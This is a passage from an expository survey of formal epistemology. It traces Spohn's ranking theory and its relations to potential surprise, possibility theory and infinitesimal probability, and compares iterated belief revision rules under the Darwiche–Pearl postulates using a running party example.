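Spohn concluded from the parallel with Jeffrey that rules of this kind start from a change that has already taken place in one part of a person's beliefs and describe how to bring the rest into line. They do not describe how a rational person responds to events in the outside world. In his view, one cannot reasonably ask whether the initial change was rational. The woman at the hotel door simply finds that beige has become a little less plausible. Ranking theory therefore does not specify how firmly to trust a newspaper or a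 glimpse of a carpet.

### Shackle and Cohen

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had proposed parts of this structure in 1949, as degrees of potential surprise for cases where he thought probability did not apply. Potential surprise runs from 0 to 1. At least one of a hypothesis and its negation has degree 0, and "A or B" has the smaller of the degrees of A and B. Ranks obey the same two laws, and Spohn wrote that Shackle's informal explanations fitted his own functions perfectly.

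They differ over conjunctions. Shackle first made the surprise of "A and B" the larger of the two separate degrees. After criticism he tried several other versions, including the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B given A, but he never defined the conditional degree. He also considered adding these last two degrees, which is the ranking-theoretic law, but rejected it. The only reason Spohn found was that Shackle thought taking the larger degree would be simpler and less unrealistic.

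The party example shows how much this choice matters. If we treat the ranks in κ as degrees of surprise, leaving aside the maximum of 1, *Both* has degree 3 and Ann's coming has degree 2. Under Shackle's equation, the surprise of Bob's coming must then be 3 given that Ann comes and 1 given that she stays away. Ann's coming would therefore count against Bob's even in κ, where the two are unrelated. Because the equation uses only the order of the degrees, the same holds for any state with this ordering, and the equation cannot distinguish κ from λ. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, notes that Shackle claimed his numbers were measurable up to a choice of unit. But the only procedure Shackle offered relied on just noticeable differences in felt surprise, and Spohn concludes that potential surprise remains an ordinal notion.

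The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed a theory of inductive support in books published in 1970 and 1977, which Spohn had not yet noticed when he worked out his own ideas. Cohen's support corresponds to positive rank, so a conjunction has as much support as its less well supported part. Cohen also treated support as a relation between evidence and hypothesis, which looks like the beginning of a conditional degree. However, in Spohn's translation, one of Cohen's principles is that making the evidence more specific never reduces a hypothesis's support. This cannot be right for conditional belief. Given only that someone is coming, the κ-agent believes with firmness 1 that Ann will stay away. The more specific information that Ann is coming removes that belief, which violates Cohen's principle.

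The same choice arises in possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed. It measures how possible a proposition is on a scale from 0 to 1, and "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two. One version defines conditional possibility using only comparisons and, as Spohn points out, the possibility of B given A can then only be 1 or the possibility of "A and B". Another version divides the possibility of "A and B" by that of A. If conditional possibility is defined by division, taking logarithms to a base between 0 and 1 turns degrees of possibility into ranks and makes possibility theory mathematically equivalent to Spohn's theory.

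## Ranks as orders of magnitude of probability (1988 to 1996)

Logarithms also connect ranks with probabilities. Suppose each step in rank stands for a fixed factor, say a hundred. A world at rank 1 is then a hundred times less likely than a world at rank 0, and a world at rank 2 is ten thousand times less likely. The difference in rank between two worlds is the number of such factors separating their probabilities. Both agents at the party consider it less likely that the two guests will come than that Ann will come alone, but the difference is one factor of a hundred in κ and four in λ.

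With a factor of a hundred, the correspondence is only approximate. If two mutually exclusive propositions have probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, the probability that either is true is 0.0101, whereas the minimum rule gives 0.01. The error shrinks as the factor grows, and in 1988 Spohn eliminated it by making the factor infinite.

### From sums to minima

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No real number fits that description, but Abraham Robinson showed in the mid-twentieth century that mathematics can consistently include such numbers. Spohn assumed a probability measure P that can take infinitesimal values, and an infinitesimal ε such that the probability of every proposition A has the same order as some power εⁿ. This means P(A) divided by εⁿ is finite but not infinitesimal. The exponent n is the rank of A. Spohn credited the idea mainly to Kurt Weichselberger.

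To see why the exponents behave as ranks, let P(A) = aεᵐ and P(B) = bεⁿ, where a and b are positive numbers of ordinary size and m ≤ n.

- If A and B exclude each other, P(A or B) = εᵐ(a + bεⁿ⁻ᵐ). The bracket is finite and not infinitesimal, so "A or B" has rank m, the smaller of the two.
- If A and B are independent, P(A∩B) = abεᵐ⁺ⁿ, so their ranks add.
- The conditional probability of B given A is P(A∩B) divided by P(A). Dividing powers of ε means subtracting exponents, which gives the conditional rank.

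Spohn's revision rule has the same explanation. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of all the worlds in a cell by the same factor. If that factor is a power of ε, the exponents of those probabilities all shift by the same amount.

We can check the two agents in the party example by setting ε to 0.01, giving each world a weight of 0.01 to the power of its rank, and dividing by the total weight. Given that Ann comes, the probability that Bob comes is ε³/(ε² + ε³) in κ, or about 0.0099, which is close to ε. In λ it is ε⁶/(ε² + ε⁶), or about 0.00000001, which is close to ε⁴. Given that Ann stays away, the probability that Bob comes is about 0.0099 in both. Bob is equally likely to come in κ whether or not Ann does, but in λ he is about a million times less likely to come if she does.

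The translation discards the coefficients a and b, so probabilities of 3ε and ε/7 both have rank 1. Propositions that are independent under P are therefore also independent in the ranks, but the converse fails. For example, if Ann's arrival tripled the probability that Bob comes from ε to 3ε, the rank would be 1 either way, and her arrival would not count as a reason to expect him.

In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, Spohn described his theory as structurally parallel to probability theory but computationally simpler. He nevertheless declined to reduce ranks to probabilities. In his 2009 survey, he objected that infinitesimal probabilities bring their own difficulties and that nobody had worked out the reduction in detail. The translation also fails in some cases, including some theorems about conditional independence between sets of variables. The theories differ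 in infinite cases too, because probability theorists usually require additivity only for countable collections of propositions, whereas Spohn wanted the minimum rule to hold for collections of any size. He mentions that Giang and Shenoy's *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (1999) relates the two theories without infinitesimals.

### Default rules

The computer scientists Goldszmidt and Pearl took the probabilistic reading more seriously. In *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996), they argued that everyday uncertainty varies so widely that orders of magnitude are often enough. For example, the probability that a new, still-wrapped book is about astrology may be less than one in a million, but it jumps to perhaps 0.999 when its owner unwraps it and sees a zodiac sign. Goldszmidt and Pearl kept only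 the position of a number's most significant digit, rather than the digit itself, as an engineer might when approximating. They wrote probabilities as polynomials in ε and took the lowest exponent as the rank, so 1 − cε has rank 0 and ε² − cε⁴ has rank 2. They also matched ranks with ordinary words. If a proposition has rank 1, the agent believes its negation. At rank 2 the agent believes the negation strongly, and at rank 3 very strongly. They called these functions ranking functions, a name that Spohn later adopted.

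They applied ranks mainly to default rules, which state what is normally the case and allow exceptions. They read "birds normally fly" to mean that a bird flies with probability at least 1 − ε. In terms of ranks, κ(not flying|bird) must be greater than 0, so the most normal flightless bird has a higher rank than the most normal flying one.

A few such rules leave most ranks undetermined. For example, "birds normally fly" does not by itself imply that red birds normally fly, though we want to conclude that they do. Goldszmidt and Pearl therefore used system-Z, a method Pearl had published in 1990. Of all the ranking functions that satisfy the rules, it selects the one that gives every world the lowest possible rank. Exactly one such function exists if the rules are consistent.

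Suppose the rules are that birds normally fly, that penguins are normally birds and that penguins normally do not fly. Flying birds that are not penguins can have rank 0. The first rule then raises flightless birds, including flightless penguins, to rank 1. The other two raise flying penguins, and penguins that are not birds, to rank 2. The lowest-ranked penguins are therefore flightless birds, so the more specific rule prevails without anyone assigning it priority. Since no rule mentions colour, red birds have the same ranks as other birds and normally fly.

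Each rule depends only on how the best worlds in which it holds compare with the best worlds that violate it, so these conclusions do not yet require distances. Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that probability models with infinitesimals generate exactly the "rational" systems of default conclusions, a class defined by a short list of closure conditions. Plausibility orderings generate the same class.

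Distances between ranks matter once rules differ in strength. Goldszmidt and Pearl compared two rules: if someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead, and if Fred is alive at one moment, he is alive at the next. People hold the first more firmly, and how firmly they should hold the second depends on whether the moments are seconds or years apart. A rule "if A, then B" of strength δ requires κ(not-B|A) to be greater than δ. At the party, both agents satisfy the rule "if Ann comes, Bob stays away" at strength 0, but only λ satisfies it at strength 3. Allowing rules to differ in strength adds little computation. For n rules, the number of logical consistency checks grows roughly as n² log n, compared with n² when all rules have strength 0.

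### Popper measures

Infinitesimals also explain how Popper functions, which Harper had used and Spohn calls Popper measures, relate to plausibility orderings. Spohn showed in 1986 that, with finitely many worlds, a Popper measure is equivalent to a sequence of ordinary probability measures p₀, p₁, p₂, …, each concentrated on worlds to which all the earlier ones give probability 0. To find a probability conditional on C, we take the first measure that gives C a positive probability and conditionalize it on C. An agent searches the layers of a plausibility ordering in the same way. A Popper measure also assigns probabilities within each layer, but it doesn't record distances between layers.

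In both κ and λ, p₀ gives probability 1 to *neither*, p₁ to *only Bob*, p₂ to *only Ann* and p₃ to *both*, so the two agents have the same Popper measure. With ε set to 0.01, their conditional probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point. If both agents then accept with firmness 2 that Ann is coming, the probability that she is coming given that Bob comes is 0.9999 in κ and about 0.01 in λ, so the small initial difference determines the result of a second revision.

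*Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten 2018) relates Popper functions to a class of probability functions with infinitesimal values. Vann McGee had concluded from an earlier result of this kind that the two approaches amount to the same thing. Spohn replied that this holds for an agent's present conditional probabilities but not for how they change, since several infinitesimal measures can correspond to one Popper measure, as in the example of the party agents.

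The obvious repair is to index the sequence by ranks instead of positions, so that *both* belongs to p₃ in κ and to p₆ in λ. In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn defines such ranked probabilities, which give each proposition a rank and an ordinary probability. They behave well formally and allow repeated revision. But anything an agent disbelieves, even slightly, has probability 0 in p₀, so believing that Bob will stay away means being certain of it. Spohn therefore does not accept the combination as an account of belief, although he finds it theoretically beautiful.

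### A thousand unlikely guests

Suppose a host has invited a thousand people, assigns rank 1 to each person's coming, and considers the arrivals independent. Each of the thousand worlds in which exactly one guest comes has rank 1, and worlds with more guests have higher ranks. The proposition that someone will come therefore has rank 1. The host's belief that nobody will come is exactly as firm as it would be if only one person had been invited.

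If rank 1 stood for a probability of 1 per cent, the host should expect about ten guests, and the chance of nobody coming would be about 1 in 23,000. A true infinitesimal avoids the conflict, because a thousand times ε is still infinitesimal, but a host would not normally consider a guest's chance of coming infinitesimal. Requiring more than rank 1 for disbelief does not help either, since a thousand worlds at rank 5 still form a proposition of rank 5.

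Ranks ignore the number of cases because they keep belief closed under conjunction, meaning that an agent who believes each of several propositions also believes that all of them are true. Belief defined as probability above a threshold is not closed in this way, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability above 0.99. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, because the probability of losing is 0.999. The agent also believes that one ticket will win, so the beliefs cannot all be true.

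A ranking function avoids this result by ruling out the beliefs about single tickets. If some ticket must win, at least one of the thousand worlds has rank 0, and if the agent treats the tickets alike, all of them do. The agent then has no opinion on whether any particular ticket will lose. The same holds for two tickets or a million, although most people would readily say that their ticket in a lottery of a million will lose.

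Goldszmidt and Pearl accepted this drawback because they thought closure mattered more. They argued that everyday chains of reasoning are short, so departures from probability are usually tolerable. This is a reasonable defence for many default rules, but it does not cover the host, whose reasoning takes a single step and goes wrong because of the number of guests.

Spohn defends closure on principle, arguing that someone who believes A and believes B but not "A and B" has not understood the word "and". Equating belief with probability 1 would preserve closure, but then conditionalization could never remove a belief, and people would have to be willing to bet their lives on everything they believe. He also argues that beliefs, unlike subjective probabilities, are true or false, which connects them with knowledge, roughly justified true belief. A probability of 0.7 may still be well informed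 or reasonable.

Huber's 2007 theorem shows that the minimum rule is hard to avoid if one wants closure. Huber measures how firmly an agent disbelieves a proposition by the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the agent stopped disbelieving it. The agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and remain so after any revision, if and only if these degrees form a ranking function and the agent updates by the ranking rules. The theorem doesn't show that this requirement of consistency and closure is right, but someone who thinks that the host should expect a guest must give up part of it.

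Probabilists can reject it. Spohn reports that Richard Jeffrey, who called his position "radical probabilism", thought epistemology needs no separate notion of belief. An agent can assign probability 0.999 to each ticket losing and probability 1 to there being a winner without paradox. On this view, there is no further question about which propositions the agent believes, and the host's mistake is to draw one conclusion from a thousand good bets. Spohn admires the position's elegance but finds it incredible that all talk of belief should be superfluous.

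The probabilist's case is strongest where the agent has to act. A host deciding how much food to order can calculate an expected number of guests from probabilities, but ranks have no comparable notion of an average. In *Rank-Based Decision Theory and Conditional Deontic Logic*, Spohn still describes the extension of ranking theory to decisions as wanting and names a 2000 proposal by Giang and Shenoy as the only one so far. He prefers to develop the theories of belief and probability side by side without reducing either to the other. The host then has one answer about what to believe and another about how much to order, with no rule connecting them.

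### Order and distance in possibility theory

Possibility theory's two versions of conditional possibility, minimum-based and product-based, give different results in the party example. We can convert the ranks into degrees of possibility by raising 0.01 to the power of each world's rank. In both κ and λ, *neither* then has possibility 1 and *only Ann* has 10⁻⁴. The world *both* has 10⁻⁶ in κ and 10⁻¹² in λ.

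Suppose each agent learns for certain that Ann is coming. Minimum-based conditioning raises the most possible Ann-world to 1, leaves the other Ann-world unchanged and reduces the rest to 0. *Both* therefore stays at 10⁻⁶ in κ and 10⁻¹² in λ. Product-based conditioning divides the possibility of each Ann-world by 0.0001, which puts *both* at 0.01 (ε) in κ and 10⁻⁸ (ε⁴) in λ, the same results that ranks give.

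Under the minimum-based rule, as under Shackle's rule for conjunctions, Ann's arrival counts as evidence against Bob's even in κ. Bob's arrival has possibility 10⁻⁶ given that Ann comes and 0.01 given that she stays away. Under the product-based rule, it has possibility 0.01 in both cases.

Ma, Liu and Benferhat (2015), in *A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States*, treat the three theories as cases of one scheme. Each theory assigns values to worlds and combines them into a value for a proposition, using the sum for probabilities, the minimum for ranks and the maximum for possibilities. They proved that Jeffrey's rule, Spohn's conditionalization and its possibilistic counterpart all satisfy one set of postulates for revision. Their scheme does not require the values to be numbers. One example uses labels from "bad" through "neutral" to "good",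 with the maximum as the combining function. Minimum-based conditioning would work on such a scale, because it only has to find the best label and move it to the top, but product-based conditioning would not, because it requires division, which is not defined for these labels.

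## Revision rules that use only the ordering (from 1993)

Many researchers wanted a theory of revision that assumes only an ordering, with no distances between levels, like a scale of labels from "bad" to "good". In the 1990s they returned to the problem of how to combine an old plausibility ordering and a piece of news into a new ordering, which Spohn had thought hopeless. Craig Boutilier defended natural revision in 1993, and Abhaya Nayak defended lexicographic revision in 1994. That same year, the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet, now called the DP postulates.

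### The DP postulates

Darwiche and Pearl's postulates keep the parts of Spohn's shift that do not need numbers. The shift moves the A-worlds as one block and the other worlds as another, so the order within each block stays the same. If the agent did not already believe A, the shift also never makes an A-world less plausible relative to a world outside A. Aravanis describes the postulates as "trying to imitate" Spohn's conditionalization. Each postulate has two forms, one about worlds and one about beliefs. In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proved the two forms equivalent for rules that satisfy the AGM postulates.

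| | When the agent learns A | Effect on beliefs after a second revision |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Two A-worlds keep their order. | If B implies A, learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning B alone. |
| C2 | Two worlds outside A keep their order. | If B contradicts A, learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning B alone. |
| C3 | An A-world that was more plausible than a world outside A stays more plausible. | If the agent would believe A on learning B, it also believes A after learning A and then B. |
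| C4 | An A-world that was at least as plausible as a world outside A stays at least as plausible. | If the agent would not disbelieve A on learning B, it does not disbelieve A after learning A and then B. |

Suppose an agent ranks four possibilities from most to least plausible as *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*, and then learns that Ann is coming. Under C1, *only Ann* must remain more plausible than *both*, because the news gives the agent no reason to change its mind about what Bob will do if Ann comes. Under C2, *neither* must likewise remain more plausible than *only Bob*. C3 and C4 prevent evidence that Ann is coming from making a world where she comes less plausible relative to one where she stays away.

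The AGM postulates allow thirteen arrangements of the three worlds below *only Ann*, and the DP postulates reduce these to five. The world *neither* must stay ahead of *only Bob*, but *both* may come before, between or after them, or tie with either one.

Lehmann (1998) pointed out in *A note on Darwiche and Pearl* that the postulates also have a joint consequence that Darwiche and Pearl had not noticed. If learning B by itself would lead the agent to believe A, then learning A first makes no difference to what the agent believes after learning B. For example, when the party agent hears that Ann is coming, it concludes that Bob is not. It would end up with the same beliefs if it had first heard that Bob was not coming.

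C2 partly answers Spohn's objection that changes in orderings are not reversible. If an agent believes that Ann is not coming, hears that she is and then that she is not, C2 guarantees that the agent returns to its original beliefs. But its ordering may have changed, so later news can lead it to a conclusion it would not have drawn before the false report.

### Why revision had to act on more than beliefs

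The 1994 version of the postulates treated revision as an operation on an agent's set of beliefs. Daniel Lehmann found that this made C2 inconsistent with the AGM postulates, and Freund and Lehmann's *Belief revision and rational inference* (1994) gave a short proof. Suppose an agent with consistent beliefs learns a contradiction and then a tautology. The contradiction makes every such agent believe everything, so they must all have the same beliefs after learning the tautology. By C2, these are the beliefs each agent would have had if it had learned only the tautology, which are its original beliefs. All agents with consistent beliefs would therefore have the same beliefs.

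The party example produces the same conflict without contradictory input. Suppose one agent believes that neither guest is coming and another believes that only Bob is. Both agents are then told that both guests are coming. Since this leaves only one world, the agents now have the same beliefs. They then hear that the report was wrong and that at least one guest is staying away. According to C2, the first agent should again believe that neither is coming, and the second that only Bob is. But a rule that takes only the present beliefs and the news as input must give both agents the same result.

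Freund and Lehmann proposed replacing C2 with a postulate of minimal influence, under which two agents who accept news that contradicts what each of them believed end up with the same beliefs, however much they disagreed before. This postulate is consistent with the AGM postulates and implies C1, C3 and C4. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, object that old beliefs should matter more than this. They also show that an "amnesic" agent, which forgets everything it believed whenever news contradicts its beliefs, satisfies the AGM postulates and C1, C3 and C4, so only C2 rules it out.

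In 1997, Darwiche and Pearl repaired the problem by letting revision act on epistemic states instead of sets of beliefs. Two epistemic states can contain the same beliefs but order possibilities differently, so the two agents at the party may revise differently even when their beliefs match. In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern conclude that both sides were right, because C2 contradicts AGM if revision acts on sets of beliefs but not if it acts on epistemic states.

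Darwiche and Pearl left epistemic states undefined, requiring only that each one determine an ordering. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, found that the repaired postulates were too weak to stop an agent from reaching different orderings after learning a sentence and after learning its double negation. The agent would have the same beliefs in both cases, but its next revision could differ. Booth and Meyer therefore required that equivalent sentences lead to the same ordering.

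### Natural revision and the red bird

Natural revision moves the most plausible A-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. Boutilier argued for it in *Revision Sequences and Nested Conditionals* (1993) on the grounds that an agent should change its conditional beliefs as little as possible. The AGM postulates already determine which worlds come first, so natural revision changes only that. Boutilier also did not need the nested conditionals that Harper had needed for repeated revision. In *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, he showed that the simple conditionals an agent accepts now determine whether it accepts "if A, then if B, then C", so we can work out the result of a series of revisions without constructing each ordering.

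Spohn had complained that natural revision treats all news as barely reliable. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) makes the rule seem more reasonable by interpreting the news as being only about current conditions. These include every layer of the ordering down to the first in which the news is true. For the party agent who hears that Ann is coming, they are *neither*, *only Bob* and *only Ann*. The agent now considers *only Ann* more plausible than the other two, but *both* lies outside these conditions, so it stays where it was.

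Natural revision by A gives the same ordering as lexicographic revision by a stronger proposition, that the actual world is one of the most plausible A-worlds. If the most plausible worlds where Ann is coming are those where she is coming alone, an agent who uses natural revision responds to "Ann is coming" exactly as an agent who uses lexicographic revision would respond to "Ann is coming alone". *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) replaces one revision with another in this way to handle sequences that combine several rules.

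Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with an example. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and as it comes closer we see that it is red. An expert then concludes that it is not a bird. We should surely still believe that it is red, since its colour had nothing to do with its being a bird. Before we see the colour, the first layer contains birds, red and not red, and the second contains non-birds, red and not red. When we see that the animal is red, natural revision moves only the red birds ahead. The non-birds remain tied, so after hearing from the expert we have no opinion about the animal's colour.

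Natural revision fails here even though it satisfies all four DP postulates. Jin and Thielscher attribute the failure to an implicit dependence, in which the belief that the animal is red has come to depend on the belief that it is a bird, although nothing we learned connected them. The DP postulates require an agent to preserve certain conditional beliefs but never require it to acquire new ones. In this example, we should acquire the conditional belief that the animal is red even if it is not a bird.

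Jin and Thielscher therefore added a postulate of Independence:

- If the agent would not disbelieve A on learning B, then it believes A after learning A and then B.
- In terms of worlds, an A-world that was at least as plausible as a world outside A becomes strictly more plausible when the agent learns A.

Before we saw the animal's colour, learning that it was not a bird would not have led us to believe it was not red. Independence therefore requires us to keep believing it is red after the expert says it is not a bird. Worlds where the animal is a red non-bird must move ahead of worlds where it is a non-bird of another colour. Booth and Meyer independently proposed the same postulate. The postulate implies C3 and C4 and excludes natural revision.

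Spohn's shift also gives the right result for the bird, because it raises all the worlds in which the animal is not red by the same amount. Jin and Thielscher proved that Independence is consistent with C1, C2 and the AGM postulates by modifying Spohn's shift to construct a rule that satisfies them all. Darwiche and Pearl had also used ranks in the only example they gave of a rule of their own.

### Lexicographic revision

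Nayak's lexicographic revision moves every A-world ahead of every other world. The AGM postulates already require the agent to accept the latest report, even if it contradicts everything the agent believed before. Nayak's rule also gives the second most recent report priority over everything before it, and so on. Booth and Meyer describe this as strengthening "most recent is best" to "more recent is better".

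Nayak and co-authors called the resulting property Recalcitrance. An agent that has just learned A keeps believing A after learning B, unless A and B are logically incompatible. Learning A and then a compatible B leads to the same beliefs as learning "A and B" together. This answers part of Spohn's complaint about the order of information, since the agent's beliefs do not depend on the order in which it receives jointly consistent reports. However, the resulting plausibility orderings may still differ, and Spohn had shown that the agent's beliefs can then differ after a later report.

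Jin and Thielscher consider Recalcitrance too strong. In their example, Alice's parents have taught her that liars are not good people. After a first date, she believes that the man she met is good. A reliable friend then tells her that he is a liar, and she accepts this. Recalcitrance requires her to keep believing that he is good and to give up what her parents taught her, however firmly she believed it. Changing her mind about the man would be at least as reasonable.

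### Restrained revision

With natural revision excluded, Booth and Meyer looked for the rule that changes an ordering least while satisfying C1, C2 and Independence, which is restrained revision. It moves the most plausible A-worlds to the front, as natural revision does. The remaining worlds keep their order, except that an A-world moves ahead of any world outside A with which it was tied. Breaking all ties in favour of A and then applying natural revision gives the same result.

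Restrained revision handles the red bird correctly because it breaks the tie between red non-birds and other non-birds. It appeals to Booth and Meyer mainly because it does not discard old information unnecessarily. An agent who receives a series of reports keeps all its original beliefs if none of the reports contradicts them, even if the reports contradict one another.

Whether that is desirable depends on the case. Darwiche and Pearl imagined an investigator who believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. Persuasive evidence points to John, and then equally persuasive evidence points to Mary. With restrained revision, the investigator concludes that Mary alone is guilty, because the original belief that there was one murderer is preserved. Darwiche and Pearl thought the investigator should conclude that both are guilty, which is the result of lexicographic revision.

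Booth and Meyer replied with a case in which we should keep the older belief. In a wildlife park, we see clearly that a distant creature is red, but we cannot tell whether it is a bird. A local person tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and turns out not to be a bird. Lexicographic revision requires us to keep the local person's rule and conclude that the creature is not red. Restrained revision lets us keep believing that it is red.

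The two cases have almost the same structure. In each, an agent starts with one belief, accepts a report that is compatible with it, and then learns something that is incompatible with the two together. Lexicographic revision always gives up the original belief, and restrained revision always gives up the first report. With ranks, the agent gives up whichever of the two is held less firmly. Suppose the investigator believes with firmness 2 that there was only one murderer. If the investigator accepts the evidence against John with firmness 3, then after the evidence against Mary the investigator concludes that both are guilty. If the firmness for John is only 1, the investigator concludes that Mary acted alone. In the park, we keep believing that the creature is red if we trust our first sighting more firmly than the local person's rule.

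### The party under all three rules

The three rules differ in when learning A and then B leads an agent to the same beliefs as learning B alone. The list below gives these cases for each rule. In all other cases, learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning "A and B" together.

| Rule | The report A makes no difference if | Belief after "Ann is coming", then "Bob is coming" |
|---|---|---|
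| Natural | the agent disbelieves B after learning A | only Bob is coming |
| Restrained | learning either A or B would lead the agent to disbelieve the other | only Bob is coming |
| Lexicographic | A and B are logically incompatible | both are coming |

The party ordering has no ties, so restrained and natural revision agree at every step. Each rule gives κ and λ the same result because they have the same ordering. With ranks, the κ-agent expected both guests and the λ-agent expected only Bob. Lexicographic revision therefore matches the rank-based result only for κ, and the other two rules match it only for λ.

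Booth and Meyer say that two propositions "counteract" when learning either would lead the agent to disbelieve the other, and they regard this as a weak form of inconsistency. That description fits λ, where each guest's arrival is a reason against the other's. But the two arrivals also counteract in κ, where they are independent. If the κ-agent learns that Ann is coming, it expects Bob to stay away only because it already expected him to. The test for counteraction therefore cannot distinguish a conflict between two propositions from separate expectations that each is false.

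Independence does not help here because it applies only if the agent would not disbelieve that Ann is coming after learning that Bob is. Both agents in the party example would disbelieve it. Nayak and co-authors had discussed a case of the same form. An agent believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety sings, and would keep either belief if it gave up the other. It learns that Tweety is not a bird and then that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and co-authors thought the only reasonable conclusion was that Tweety is neither a bird nor a singer.

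Jin and Thielscher disagree. The agent might have firmly believed that Tweety is a bird if Tweety does not sing, and might still hold this conditional more firmly than the news that Tweety is not a bird. If it then learned that Tweety does not sing, it would conclude that Tweety is a bird after all. This is a good defence of allowing both conclusions, but it depends on how firmly the agent holds the conditional compared with the news. The original ordering does not settle that comparison, because κ and λ share the ordering but differ on this point.

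Booth and Meyer suggest enriching epistemic states so that an agent can choose the rule that suits the context. This would partly answer Spohn's complaint that each rule fixes how firmly the agent accepts news. The agent could use lexicographic revision for what Ann says herself and restrained revision for a stranger's remark. However, choosing by source would not separate κ from λ, because both agents hear the same news from equally reliable sources. The choice would also have to depend on how the agent thinks the two arrivals are related, which the ordering does not record.

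### Five witnesses and two coins

*Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes C1, C3 and C4 as fairly uncontroversial but notes criticism of C2. Robert Stalnaker gave a counterexample, which Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) examine in detail in *When is an example a counterexample?*. Someone flips two fair coins and puts each in a closed box. Alice reports that the first coin shows heads, and Bert reports that the second does. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable than Alice and Bert, then contradict them. Carla reports that the first coin shows tails, and Dora reports that the second does. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the first coin shows heads.

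Since Elmer said nothing about the second coin, we should believe Dora's report that it shows tails. But if we learned both Carla's and Dora's reports as the single proposition that both coins show tails, Elmer's report contradicts that proposition. C2 then requires us to believe what we would have believed if Carla and Dora had never spoken, which is that both coins show heads. Stalnaker objected that C2 requires us to "take back the totality of any information that is overturned", although Elmer's report casts doubt on only half of it.

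Using ranks does not avoid this result, because Spohn's shift also satisfies C2. Suppose the agent starts with all four combinations at rank 0, then accepts "both heads" with firmness 1, and then "both tails" with firmness 2. "Both heads" now has rank 2, and "heads for the first coin, tails for the second" has rank 3. When Elmer reports heads for the first coin, the agent concludes that both coins show heads.

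Pacuit and colleagues reply that the fault may lie in how we applied the theory. In their diagram of the case under lexicographic revision, an agent who learns "both heads" and then "both tails" comes to think that the coins probably match, though nothing in the story supports this. They then construct a probabilistic model in which each world specifies what the witnesses report as well as how the coins landed. If the reports are independent and later ones are more reliable, the agent ends up assigning a high probability to the first coin showing heads and the second tails. A case does not refute C2 if we left out information that the conclusion depends on.

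Jin and Thielscher gave a related reply to Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, who had objected to C2 with an example about an electric circuit. An agent learns that the circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and then that the adder does not. C2 can make the agent lose its belief that the multiplier works. Jin and Thielscher answer that C2 is meant for news that arrives as one indivisible piece. An agent that learned about the components separately would keep its belief about the multiplier, thanks to Independence. They also argue that if news of A gives no reason to reorder the A-worlds, it gives no reason to reorder the other worlds.

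Separating the reports helps with the coins under some rules but not all. If the ranked agent accepts the reports one at a time, with firmness 1 for Alice and Bert and 2 for Carla and Dora, it ends with *both tails* at 0, each mixed combination at 2 and *both heads* at 4. Elmer's report then leads it to the right conclusion, as it does under lexicographic revision. Under natural revision, the agent still ends up believing that both coins show heads. Under restrained revision, it reaches the right conclusion, but before that, Dora's report about the second coin makes it drop Carla's report about the first.

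The reply therefore saves C2 but requires deciding what counts as a single piece of news. Pacuit and colleagues acknowledge that belief revision theory offers no guidance on this. Stalnaker concluded that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing the agent's information about its sources.

### Why these three rules

Many other rules satisfy the AGM and DP postulates, but discussions of repeated revision usually focus on the same three. In *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity*, Chandler and Booth (2019) looked for a property that distinguishes these three from the rest. They found it in voting theory, where a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how its members rank those two. In revision, the old ordering and the news correspond to the voters, and the worlds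 correspond to the candidates.

The condition applies to any two worlds that are not among the most plausible A-worlds. After the agent learns A, their order may depend only on their old order and on which of them are A-worlds. In *Elementary Belief Revision Operators* (2022), Chandler and Booth proved that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are the only rules that satisfy this condition together with the AGM and DP postulates. They also corrected a mistake in their earlier proof and showed that an additional condition they had used was unnecessary.

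The proof first shows that a rule must treat all such pairs alike. C1 and C2 settle the order of two worlds that are both inside A or both outside it. That leaves the pairs with one world on each side:

- If the A-world was ahead, C3 keeps it ahead.
- If the two worlds were tied, C4 allows the A-world to stay level or move ahead.
- If the A-world was behind, it may stay behind, draw level or move ahead.

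This gives six combinations, but three of them do not produce an ordering. Two fail because an A-world cannot become tied with every world that was ahead of it, since some of those worlds may have been ahead of others and C2 keeps them that way. The third fails because an A-world cannot overtake the worlds ahead of it and stay tied with a world it was tied with, since C2 keeps the overtaken worlds ahead of that world. The remaining three combinations are the three rules. In natural revision, ties remain and A-worlds that were behind stay behind. In restrained revision, A-worlds move ahead of worlds they were tied with but otherwise stay behind. In lexicographic revision, they move ahead in both cases.

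In the party example, the DP postulates left five orderings after the news that Ann is coming. The new condition leaves two. *Both* is ahead of *neither* and *only Bob* in one ordering and behind them in the other.

Without the exemption for the most plausible A-worlds, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting applies, and one of the two "voters" must be a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. The agent has to accept the news, so the news must be the dictator, which leaves lexicographic revision as the only option.

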